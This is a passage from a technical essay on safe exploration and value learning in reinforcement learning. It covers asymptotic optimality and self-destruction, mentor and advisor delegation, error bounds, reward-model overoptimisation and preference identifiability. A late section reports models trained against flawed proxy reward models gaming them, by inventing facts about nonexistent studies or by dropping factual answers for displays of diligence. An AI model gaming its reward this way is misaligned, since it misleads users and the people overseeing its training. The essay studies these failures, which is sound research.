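as time $t$ goes on, where $h_{<t}$ is everything that has happened so far. Both values start from the present history, so the agent only has to do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent in a trap passes automatically, because no other policy would do better there. A weaker version of the definition requires only that the average of the gaps goes to 0.

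Cohen and colleagues prove that, for a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. The event that matters here is the agent's destruction. An event is *accessible infinitely often* if some recognisable kind of situation keeps coming up in which following a certain computable plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε. Otherwise the event *becomes inaccessible*.

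The agent is eventually destroyed, or it reaches a point after which it never again has a real opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. A capable agent in the real world almost always has some way to destroy itself, and it could lose every such way only by losing most of its abilities. A chess program would lose nothing, because it never had such opportunities.

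The proof requires that the agent's value in the true environment not approach 1, an assumption Cohen and colleagues call *No Heaven*. This means the environment can't settle into giving nearly the highest reward forever, though high rewards may still come up infinitely often.

The first step of the proof is to show that the agent must try everything. Suppose it follows some plan from a recurring situation $n$ times and then never again. Imagine an environment that is identical to the real one until the agent tries the plan for the $(n+1)$th time, and then gives the highest reward forever. A computer could calculate this environment's probabilities, and nothing in the agent's history distinguishes it from the real one. The agent isn't asymptotically optimal in this environment, because it keeps getting less than the available value of 1. But it has to be asymptotically optimal everywhere,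 so it must try the plan again, and by the same argument it must keep trying it forever.

If a plan destroys the agent with probability at least ε each time, the chance of surviving $N$ separate tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, which goes to 0 as $N$ grows. With ε at 1%, the agent has less than a 5% chance of surviving 300 tries.

One of the paper's three authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous by never trying. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

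AIXI isn't asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring altogether. Cohen and colleagues think this seems reasonable given their theorem, though it looked like a defect in a robot that let its plant droop forever because it believed water was deadly. In their example, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent thinks it as likely as not that the date will never come. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. If it tries at step 100 and gets no reward, another try is worth at most about 0.455, so it stays with the safe action.

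The theorem sets no time by which the agent will be destroyed, so its destruction might be very far off. The theorem also depends on requiring the agent to do well eventually in every computable environment, and a designer can drop that requirement. An oracle that reports $Q^*$ also weakens the first step of the proof, because a low score already accounts for anything good that further tries would soon lead to. An agent with such scores only has to try each action once in each state, rather than repeatedly, but if an action is fatal, one try is enough to destroy the agent.

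### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee has beliefs about its environment and the mentor's behavior. At each step it either takes the action with the highest expected reward under those beliefs or lets the mentor choose. The more it expects to learn from watching the mentor for a while, the more likely it is to let the mentor choose.

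Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it has only a finite amount to learn, and the probability that it calls on the mentor goes to 0. By then it can accurately predict the results of both the mentor's policy and its own. If the mentor's policy were better, Mentee would predict this and change its behaviour. Its value therefore ends up at least as high as the mentor's, and possibly higher.

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a simulated grid of 100 cells, each with a 20% chance of containing a trap that gives a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Mentee called on the mentor in about 7% of steps. On average over 20 runs, Mentee earned more reward than the mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps.

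The guarantee does not rule out traps. Cohen and colleagues point out that only Mentee's exploration is safe. When Mentee acts by itself, it might generalise badly and enter a trap. The theorem also compares Mentee with the mentor starting from Mentee's present history, so a Mentee already stuck in a trap would satisfy it, because the mentor could do no better from there.

### An advisor who knows everything

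Vanessa Kosoy's guarantees count the loss from the start, so an agent can't meet them by falling into a trap and then acting as well as it can from there. In *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017), an agent that knows neither the environment nor the reward function can hand any decision to an advisor that knows both. This makes the advisor much like the oracle, except that it acts instead of giving scores and doesn't always choose the best action. It may be a *soft maximiser*, which takes better actions more often. For example, its chance of taking an action might be proportional to $e^{\beta Q^*}$, with $Q^*$ on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger β makes the advisor more reliable.

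The agent discounts by a factor of $e^{-1/t}$ per step, so roughly the next $t$ steps matter to it. Kosoy proves that if β grows faster than $t^{2/3}$, there is an agent whose value approaches the best possible as $t$ grows. The result requires the agent to consider a countable set of hypotheses that includes the true one.

One example has three actions: a trap, one that gives no reward, and one that gives a reward of 1. Over a horizon of $t$ steps, the advisor almost never enters the trap. But it spends nearly half its steps on the action that gives no reward, because each wasted step loses only about $1/t$ of the total value. The agent lets the advisor make on the order of $t^{2/3}$ decisions, then always takes the action the advisor took most often. For a horizon of a million steps, $t^{2/3}$ is 10,000. The advisor alone would earn about half the possible reward, while the agent earns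 nearly all of it.

A commenter explains where the power of 2/3 comes from. Suppose the agent hands over to the advisor whenever the expected loss from acting alone exceeds $\beta^{-1}t^{-1/x}$. Acting alone for about $t$ steps then loses at most about $\beta^{-1}t^{1-1/x}$. The agent hands over about $t^{2/x}$ times and loses about $\beta^{-1}$ each time because the advisor chooses imperfectly, for a total of $\beta^{-1}t^{2/x}$. Handing over more readily reduces the first loss and raises the second. The two balance when $x = 3$, which leaves a loss of about $t^{2/3}/\beta$. This goes to 0 only if $\beta$ grows faster than $t^{2/3}$.

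Another commenter, Tom, objects that a soft maximiser takes every action with some positive probability, including the fatal one. An agent that relies on it would then fall into a trap with some probability $p$ and lose about $pt$ over $t$ steps, which is a constant share of the total. Kosoy replies that this would be right for a fixed policy, but in her setting both the advisor's policy and the agent's depend on $t$. As the horizon gets longer, $p$ goes to 0, and so does the share lost. Tom also suggests that if a trap is infinitely bad, the agent should always ask. Kosoy answers that nothing is infinitely bad here, because discounting keeps the total value bounded, so the agent can accept a small enough risk.

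I find no error in the replies as mathematics, but they do show how much the theorem demands of the advisor.

With a horizon of only 1,000 steps, $t^{2/3}$ is 100. An advisor with a β of 100 would enter the trap less than once in $10^{43}$ choices. No surgeon or pilot is that careful, and Kosoy herself calls the assumption unrealistically strong.

She also considers an advisor that has only beliefs about the environment. The agent then does as well as possible according to the advisor's beliefs, which she argues is the most anyone can expect. If an action is a trap in one possible world and necessary for success in another, and nothing distinguishes the two worlds beforehand, an advisor that doesn't know which world it is in can't protect the agent.

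### An advisor who only has to avoid traps

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy's essay of October 2017, asks much less of the advisor. The agent now sees its own rewards, and the environment has a finite number of states. Her 2019 paper calls an advisor *ε-sane* if it meets two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
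- It takes an action that is optimal in the long term with probability greater than ε.

The advisor can otherwise be quite poor. If no action leads to a trap, an advisor that acts at random is sufficient, as long as ε is small enough.

The agent starts with $N$ hypotheses, all equally likely. Each combines a guess about the environment with a guess about how the advisor behaves. The agent then proceeds as follows:

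1. At the start of each interval of $T$ steps, pick a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its present probability, and plan to act optimally as if it were true.
2. Before each planned action, check whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, take it. If not, let the advisor choose.
3. Update the probabilities after each step, using the advisor's choice if there was one, and discard any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

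If the agent discards the hypothesis it is following, it spends the rest of the interval taking actions that pass the check. When no action passes, it lets the advisor choose. The check works because a sane advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take is safe.

Suppose *a* is fatal in one possible environment and *b* is fatal in the other. Neither action passes the check, because the advisor would never take *a* in the first environment or *b* in the second. The agent could not safely learn which action is fatal by trying them, so it lets the advisor choose. If the advisor takes *a*, the probability that *a* is fatal drops to 0, and the agent takes *a* from then on without needing to ask again.

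For γ close enough to 1 and suitable choices of $T$ and η, Kosoy proves that under every hypothesis

$$\text{regret} \le C\,\Xi\,(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

where regret is on a scale from 0 to 1 and $C$ is a fixed constant. The factor Ξ grows with the number of hypotheses, the number of actions, $1/\varepsilon$ and the cost of ordinary mistakes. The bound goes to 0 as γ approaches 1, though slowly. Raising the horizon from about 10,000 steps to 100 million makes the bound ten times smaller. The typical number of requests grows at the same slow rate, so it becomes only ten times larger. The number of hypotheses matters more, because ten times as many make the bound over thirty times larger.

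Cohen and colleagues describe Kosoy's agent as taking an action in a state only if it has seen the advisor do so there. A commenter who suggested the same thing elsewhere was told that this is not quite right. The agent needs only enough confidence that the advisor could take the action, so it can generalise from one state to another. If it had to see the advisor act in every state, the regret bound would grow with the number of states instead of the number of hypotheses.

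A comment under the 2017 essay objects that the result seems to cover only ergodic environments, because a proof there discards unreachable states. This looks like a misunderstanding, because discarding states that the agent can't reach from its starting point doesn't remove traps, which are states it can reach but can't leave.

Kosoy herself makes the more serious criticism that the requirement is still unrealistic for humans, because it assumes that the advisor can already avoid any catastrophe. If people want an AI system to prevent disasters that they can't prevent themselves, no human is a sane advisor in this sense. She has since worked on versions in which following the advisor carries a small risk.

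### Safe in the end or safe throughout

A risk that shrinks to zero over time can still be deadly, because survival depends on the total risk. Suppose an agent keeps returning to a state where one in ten of its random actions is fatal and its non-random actions are safe. The table shows its chance of survival under three exploration schedules.

| Chance of a random action on visit $n$ | Alive after 1,000 visits | Alive after 1,000,000 visits | Alive for ever |
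| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/10 | 0.004% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 1/n | 47% | 24% | 0 |
| 1/n² | 84% | 84% | 84% |

The 1/n schedule would let the agent correct any bad estimate, but it is certain to kill the agent eventually. With 1/n², the agent will probably live forever, but it may never correct an early mistake.

In *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* (2019), Michael Cohen argues that no agent can be safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1. Suppose an agent correctly learns from its observations what people would want on reflection. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that everyone would be better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a tiny chance they will write exactly that sequence. In the long run such errors are rare enough for a competent learner to cope with, so the agent could still be safe *asymptotically*.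 Cohen says he would happily accept the risk from cosmic rays, but he wants to know whether designers can aim for anything stronger than safety in the limit.

One commenter suggests a *probably approximately correct* guarantee, under which the agent would be within some margin of optimal by time $T$ with probability at least $1-\delta$, and $\delta$ would shrink as $T$ grew. The commenter expects this to be possible for Markov decision processes but probably not for general environments. Such a guarantee improves on one that holds only in the limit, because it applies by a specific time. But if the margin is measured against the best the agent can do from its situation at time $T$, the agent could do irreparable harm before then and still meet the guarantee.

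Another reply describes delegative reinforcement learning as safe "not just asymptotically", since its regret bound includes the agent's losses while learning. To extend the approach beyond finite environments, the same discussion considers an assumption that some baseline policy never strays too far from the best course, measured by how long it would take to get back. One participant objects that this is usually impossible in the real world. The answer is that most superficially reasonable actions have no important irreversible consequences, so the assumption may hold approximately. This seems plausible for most household chores but is least plausible for surgery and other tasks where people worry most about traps.

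Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, give a guarantee for a whole run of $T$ steps. Each step's payoff $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs together gives the probability of getting through the entire run. The agent never sees them, because in real life one sees only whether a catastrophe happened. It can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do. Its regret is the mentor's chance of getting through minus its own:

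$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the situation, $y_t$ is the agent's action and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy. Plaut and colleagues prove that the expected value of $R_T$ and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor both go to 0 as $T$ grows. The agent has to be more careful at every step when $T$ is larger.

This approach assumes *local generalisation*, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. The mentor's policy must also belong to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. The agent keeps a set of candidate policies, gives more weight to those that have agreed with the mentor, and usually follows one of them. It asks the mentor for help if it has not seen the mentor take the action it is about to take in a similar enough situation. The agent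 makes few mistakes because it learns, and asking in unfamiliar situations keeps those mistakes small.

Unless the mentor's policy belongs to a learnable class, any agent that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions and picks the safe action in each one independently. Help in one region reveals nothing about the safe action in the others, so the agent must guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk, but the agent makes so many that the probability of catastrophe approaches 1.

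An agent might avoid catastrophe but achieve nothing else. The 2025 paper extends the result to earning reward in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. After an irreparable mistake, the agent can lose its reward on every later step, so a total excess risk of $r$ can reduce total reward by about $rT$ over a run of $T$ steps. Since $r$ goes to 0, the average loss per step does too. Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first formal proof that an agent can earn high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown, dangerous environment of this kind.

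The agent becomes self-sufficient very slowly when situations are complicated. If describing a situation takes $n$ numbers, the share of steps on which the agent asks its mentor for help shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ over $T$ steps. Leaving aside constant factors, with one number the share would fall to 1% after 100 million steps. With ten numbers it would still be 43% at that point, and reaching 1% would take $10^{44}$ steps. The agent must also measure the similarity between situations perfectly, and recognising unfamiliar situations reliably remains a major open problem. Kosoy's 2019 result covers only finite environments, but its agent can approach optimal behaviour with a mediocre advisor, whereas this one is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as its mentor.

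### Knowing the traps and being asked in time

The agent still dies half the time when the oracle scores the ten actions afterwards, even though the oracle knows which one is fatal. It also dies half the time if it instead consults an advisor beforehand who knows nothing about the actions and suggests them at random. The danger disappears only if the agent consults someone who knows which actions are traps, and does so before acting. An omniscient oracle always has this knowledge, so the remaining question is when it gives its scores. The agent can ask a human advisor in time, but the human may not know which actions are traps.

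The advisor doesn't need to know much else. Suppose it knows only which of the ten actions is fatal, and picks at random from the other nine. If the agent lets it choose each time, the agent is never in danger, and the best action comes up after nine requests on average. The oracle scores each action afterwards, so the agent can recognise the best one. Late scores are therefore useful, as long as something else keeps the agent alive to receive them.

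Asking the oracle in advance isn't enough if it reports only the day's reward. Suppose a spray makes a drooping plant thrive for one day and kills it overnight. Spraying would earn the robot 2 that day, the most it can earn in a day, so the robot couldn't tell from the reward that the spray was harmful. The spray's $Q^*$ is also 2, but watering a dry plant has a $Q^*$ of 10, so an oracle that reported $Q^*$ in advance would lead the robot to keep the plant alive.

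Even $Q^*$ barely lowers an action's score for a trap that takes a long time to close. With a discount factor of 0.9, the plant's death in 100 days lowers today's value by only about 0.0003, so the robot would let the plant die for any larger gain this morning. Kosoy avoids this by defining traps in terms of the value an action destroys as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The robot with a discount factor of 0.9 is making a mistake only if the owner, on reflection, would care more about her plant 100 days from now than that discount factor implies.

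## Separating the value problem from the learning problem

Whether the robot is wrong to let the plant die in 100 days depends on what its owner would want on reflection, and more practice won't tell it. To separate failures of this kind from failures of learning, one can compare three policies by their true value $J$, meaning their value under the extrapolated preferences. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy, $\hat\pi$ the policy that does best by the scores the agent actually receives, and $\pi$ the policy it ends up with. The total loss is then the sum of two terms:

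$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) = \underbrace{\big[J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi)\big]}_{\text{value gap}} + \underbrace{\big[J(\hat\pi) - J(\pi)\big]}_{\text{learning gap}}$$

The *value gap* is what the agent would lose by following the available scores perfectly, and it is zero when the scores come from a perfect oracle. The *learning gap* is the further loss from not following those scores perfectly.

The equation always holds, because $J(\hat\pi)$ cancels, but the two gaps are not independent. Suppose the best policy is worth 10, the policy that is optimal for some wrong scores is worth 2, and the learned policy is worth 6. The value gap is 8, and the learning gap is −4 because the agent did better by failing to fully optimise the wrong scores. If an engineer improved its training until the learning gap was zero, the total loss would double from 4 to 8.

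The learning gap can also be negative in the plant example. Starting from dry soil, a robot that perfectly follows the owner's note waters every day, which is worth −1.7, while the behaviour of a robot that never learns to pour water is worth 5. The second robot has a value gap of 11.7 and a learning gap of −6.7.

With a perfect oracle, the learning gap can't be negative, because no policy is better than the one the scores favour. Any reduction in the gap is therefore a real improvement. If the scores are wrong, an engineer who sees the agent getting better at its task can't tell whether it is also getting better at doing what people want.

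The split also becomes arbitrary when policies tie under the oracle's scores. If the oracle gave every action a score of 5, all policies would tie. One could then take $\hat\pi$ to be the best policy and attribute the whole loss to learning, or take it to be the agent's own policy and attribute the whole loss to the scores.

Some plans for building safe AI follow the same division: designers capture what people want in an objective, then train a system to care only about that objective. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues against this in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, which the Center for Human-Compatible AI summarised in 2023. He claims that each step involves an unnecessary assumption or a serious but avoidable difficulty. His objection is to this way of building systems and doesn't apply to the equation, which only accounts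 for a loss after the fact and doesn't imply that anyone should solve the two problems one after the other.

### How much a small error can cost

Suppose the oracle reports $\hat Q$ instead of $Q^*$, and no score is wrong by more than ε, in any state or for any action. The agent takes the action with the highest reported score. Call that action $\hat a$ and the truly best one $a^*$. Then

$$Q^*(s,\hat a) \ge \hat Q(s,\hat a) - \varepsilon \ge \hat Q(s,a^*) - \varepsilon \ge Q^*(s,a^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

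The middle step holds because the agent chose $\hat a$ for its score, and the other two use the limit on the errors. Each action therefore falls short of the best one by at most 2ε. An agent's regret is the discounted sum of these shortfalls, so

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, 2\varepsilon = \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 20. Each mistake loses at most 0.2, but the agent can make one at every step, and at this discount factor infinitely many steps have the same total weight as 100 undiscounted steps.

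If the scores can be wrong by 0.25, the loss in the plant example can reach the formula's maximum of 2 × 0.25 ÷ 0.1 = 5. When the soil is dry, watering is worth 10 and leaving the plant alone is worth 9.5, so the oracle might report 9.75 for both. A robot that breaks the tie by doing nothing will do nothing every morning, and its value will be 5 instead of 10. An error of about 2.5% in two scores is therefore enough to halve the result. Errors below 0.2 would do no harm in this example, because every wrong action is worth at least 0.4 less than the best one.

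The same limit applies if the oracle reports rewards that are wrong by at most ε and the agent plans perfectly. Each policy's total reward is then off by at most ε/(1−γ), and one policy's total can be too high while another's is too low.

The bound requires the scores to be nearly right everywhere. People who train a scorer on examples usually know only that it is nearly right on average, in situations like the examples. An agent looking for high scores may spend its time in quite different situations.

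### Why the highest score is usually too high

Suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 actions that are all worth 0. Each action's score has an independent random error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The highest score will be about 3.2, compared with about 1.5 if there were only ten actions. An agent that picks the action with the highest score is therefore partly selecting for large errors.

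If the actions really do differ, part of the apparent gain is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for how much. Let $X$ be an action's true value and $Z$ an independent error, both normally distributed, and let the score be $S = X + Z$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid S=s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

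Suppose an action's score is its true value plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On average, half of the score is then true value. Among 1,000 such actions, the highest score is about 4.6, and the action that earns it is worth about 2.3. The agent gets less than the score indicates, but it has still chosen well, and it would do better by searching among more actions.

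Noise of this kind can't explain why a better search would do harm. That happens only if the scorer makes large errors in rare cases. Suppose one reply in a thousand is worth −10 but gets a score of 100. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of ten replies will come across such a reply about 1% of the time. An agent that picks from 10,000 will almost always find one and choose it, ending up with a higher score but a worse reply.

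A learner can also create overestimates itself. The formula for $Q^*$ uses the highest score available in the next state. When a learner applies it to its own noisy estimates, the highest one tends to be too high, and the error passes back to earlier states. Suppose every state has ten equally good actions, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The largest of ten such errors averages about 1.54, so the average overestimate $b$ satisfies $b = \gamma(b + 1.54)$, which gives about 14 when γ is 0.9. If some states offered more actions than others, the learner would overestimate those states more and favour actions that lead to them. An oracle that reports exact $Q^*$ removes this problem, but one that reports only rewards does not.

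### Putting a known standard in the oracle's place

Nobody can measure the two gaps for human values as a whole, because that would require knowing $J$. Experimenters instead define a standard they can compute. The "synthetic oracle" in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compared clips one or two seconds long and always chose the one with the higher true reward. A neural network learned a reward function from the oracle's choices, and the agent trained on this learned reward.

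On eight simulated robotics tasks, an agent trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched one trained on the true reward, and with 1,400 it slightly outperformed it. The paper suggests that learning was easier because the learned function also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to reward. In other environments, rewarding means as if they were ends in this way can produce terrible behaviour.

Results on seven Atari games were more mixed. With 3,300 synthetic comparisons, the agent matched or nearly matched ordinary training in *Beam Rider* and *Pong*, but it never caught up in *Space Invaders* and *Breakout*. In most games, human feedback worked about as well as the synthetic oracle's or slightly worse. It worked better on a robotics task with a four-legged walker, apparently because the raters were instructed to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

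The paper also reports results from collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. In *Pong*, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but never tried to win any, which made rallies extremely long. The oracle's judgements were perfect, but they covered only the play of an untrained agent, so the network learned only part of the true reward.

By the definition above, this loss belongs to the value gap because the agent was following the wrong scores. Yet the standard itself was right, and more comparisons from later play would have helped. Counting the oracle's judgements as the available scores would instead put the same loss in the learning gap. Anyone using the split therefore has to specify which scores it starts from.

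Gao and colleagues applied the method to language models, using the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the *gold* model, in place of human judgement. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that they chose a large model because a small model learning to imitate a large one resembles a large model learning to imitate people. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the experimenters trained *proxy* reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

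They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was *best-of-n* sampling, in which the model writes $n$ responses and the proxy picks one. To measure the amount of optimisation they used the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the original. With $d$ as its square root, the gold score under best-of-n followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

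where α and β depend on the proxy. The score rises until $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls, and at $d = \alpha/\beta$ all the improvement has gone. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with $n$ up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with $n$ up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve with $\log d$ in place of the second $d$. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

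Engineers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model. In these experiments, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Stopping early is a deliberate way to give an agent with flawed scores a negative learning gap.

Gao and colleagues infer that the errors can't all be simple noise, because if they were, the gold score would keep rising. They attribute the errors mainly to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. They note that their setting leaves out the mismatch between the labels people give and what people intend. Since the gold model is right by stipulation, the experiment can't measure what would be lost if it were wrong.

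Two papers from the autumn of 2026 repeat the experiment with newer models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the best achievable gold score depends on the number of comparisons $M$. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion, and $M$ runs from 600 to 300,000. In theory, they show, the gain grows roughly as

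$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence that the designer allows. The derivation treats responses as random draws from a normal distribution. The highest of $N$ such draws grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log N}$, and $M$ comparisons can give information about at most $2M$ responses. A policy that has to stay within $K$ of the original can't be very selective either, so the gain depends on whichever limit is tighter.

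This growth is slow. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by only about 40%. Doubling it would take about 130 billion comparisons.

The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score when the labels were exact, and about 95% to 96% when random noise changed a third of them. A curve in $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, so the evidence for the square root is weaker there. Aouad and colleagues found each peak by looking at the gold score, which a designer working with real people does not have. The designer would have to use the theory to decide where to stop. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the rule with human preferences or by training a policy.

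*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) trained small language models by reinforcement learning and used the average of two gold models as the gold score. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy score had no matching gain in the gold score. The gold score levelled off instead of collapsing, falling at most 0.1 standard deviations from its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty on moving away from the original model, a penalty that Gao and colleagues had mostly set to zero. The gold score did fall further in a run with a weaker penalty.

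Their most useful comparison is between two equally accurate proxies, which each agreed with the gold standard on about 80% of new pairs. One was built on a Qwen model and gave higher scores to confident details. Language models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, compared with 83% to 95% before training. The other was built on a Llama model and gave higher scores to displays of diligence. Language models trained on it mostly stopped answering factual questions and instead explained how to look up the answer. For one of them, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 35% to 2%.

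A scorer's average accuracy is a poor guide to how an agent trained on its scores will behave. The training depends on which mistakes the scorer makes, and the average doesn't show that.

The gold models used as the standard in these experiments are also less reliable than their name suggests. Wang and colleagues' two gold models disagreed on about 9% of pairs, and two judges from another family of models disagreed with the gold models' average on about 14%. Some of the apparently unearned gain may reflect the gold models' mistakes.

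### Granting the learning instead

One can also make the opposite assumption, that learning poses no difficulty, and ask how much of the value problem remains. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, does this in *What is ambitious value learning?* He distinguishes defining the behaviour we want from computing it, and allows definitions that would be hopelessly impractical to compute. One proposed definition is *ambitious value learning*, in which the system uses human behaviour to learn an explicit utility function that captures what people care about, then maximises it. Copying people isn't enough, because the aim is to make the world better than they could by themselves.

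Shah assumes unlimited computation and data. The data could even include what a person would do in any simulated world, with false memories of how they got there. This removes practical difficulties such as having to act on a half-learned utility function or apply one in situations unlike those the system learned from. These difficulties belong to the learning problem, and Shah sets them aside to ask whether the definition is any good.

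One commenter objects that a person with different experiences would have different values, so the simulations might not reveal a single utility function. Shah suggests starting from the person as they are now and keeping their real memories, though he accepts that if values depend this heavily on experience, any method that looks for one true utility function has a problem. The same difficulty arose when the owner's attitude to bonsai depended on the order in which she reflected, and unlimited data doesn't remove it.

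Christiano sets a similar challenge in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. Given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, the problem is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version because it removes all the practical obstacles, and he thinks it remains wide open.

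Predicting a person more accurately doesn't tell a robot how to do better than she does. A perfect model of the plant's owner would predict that she waters it every day, and a robot that acted on the prediction would kill the plant. To do better, the robot needs to know which of her actions are mistakes. Christiano argues that modelling these mistakes is the main part of the problem. Such a model can't be learned in the usual way, because predicting her actions accurately doesn't test whether it is correct. Asking what the brain is really optimising may not help either, because he thinks the most likely principled answer is reproductive success, rather than the values researchers want to find.

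He accepts that simple models of error work well enough in narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city.

### What complete knowledge of behaviour leaves open

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalise this difficulty as a theorem. They explicitly separate out the effect of the observer's learning by assuming that the observer already knows everything the person would do. They describe the person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. A pair $(p, R)$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

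Every reward function $R$ fits the policy π, because one can pair $R$ with a planner that ignores it and always produces π. Several quite different accounts of the plant's owner therefore explain her daily watering equally well.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What a capable robot would do for her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a thriving plant | sensibly, but with a false belief about water | water only when the soil is dry |
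| nothing | waters regardless of what she wants | anything |
| to water every day, for its own sake | perfectly | water every day |
| never to water | always takes the action she likes least | never water |
| the reverse of the first row | the reverse of the first row | water every day, which kills the plant |

Observing her further can't decide between the rows, because they all predict the same behaviour. In the last row, she wouldn't even need to be perverse. Watering every day is the worst policy for the plant, so someone who understood plants perfectly and wanted the opposite of a healthy plant would do it.

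A robot can't protect itself by choosing a cautious policy either. Suppose it doesn't know whether the owner has the rewards in the first row or their exact negatives. From dry soil, the best policy by the original rewards is worth 10 and the worst −1.7, a difference of 11.7. Never watering is worth 5, so relative to the best policy it loses 5 if the original rewards are right and 6.7 if the reversed ones are. For any policy the two losses add up to 11.7, so at least one is 5.85 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result of this kind, that every policy loses at least half of the greatest possible loss under some reward function.

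Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that results like this are unsurprising when nothing is assumed about the planner. Scientists face the same problem with any data, since infinitely many theories fit, and they usually prefer the simplest. The more surprising result in the paper is that choosing the simplest pair doesn't help here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits can generate the person's behaviour with a few extra instructions, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. The useless explanations in the second, third and fourth rows of the table are about as simple as possible, because each can be built from the behaviour with a few extra instructions. For example, a program for the third row only has to give a reward of 1 to whatever she does.

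A sensible explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is and why, for instance, an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this but don't prove it. The argument also depends on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol.

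Even if the conjecture were false, simplicity could not rule out the last row. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes only a couple of extra instructions, so a sensible explanation and its reversal are always nearly the same length.

Knowing what happens inside the person's head would provide more evidence than behaviour alone, but a commenter on Shah's essay points out that somebody would still have to decide how to interpret it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about what counts as a preference and what counts as a mistake, and that these can't be derived from observation. They note that people often agree about when others are being irrational, so people must already share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number will be enough.

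The oracle therefore needs more than complete knowledge of behaviour. When it scores the robot's actions by a different note from the one the owner left, it treats her belief about water as a mistake and her wish for a healthy plant as a preference. The thought experiment assumes that the oracle distinguishes mistakes from preferences correctly.

### Watching someone who is still learning

The person being observed may also be learning. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that recommends films to someone who is still finding out which kinds they like. The system sees what the person chooses but not how much they enjoy it, and what it can work out about their tastes depends on how they learn.

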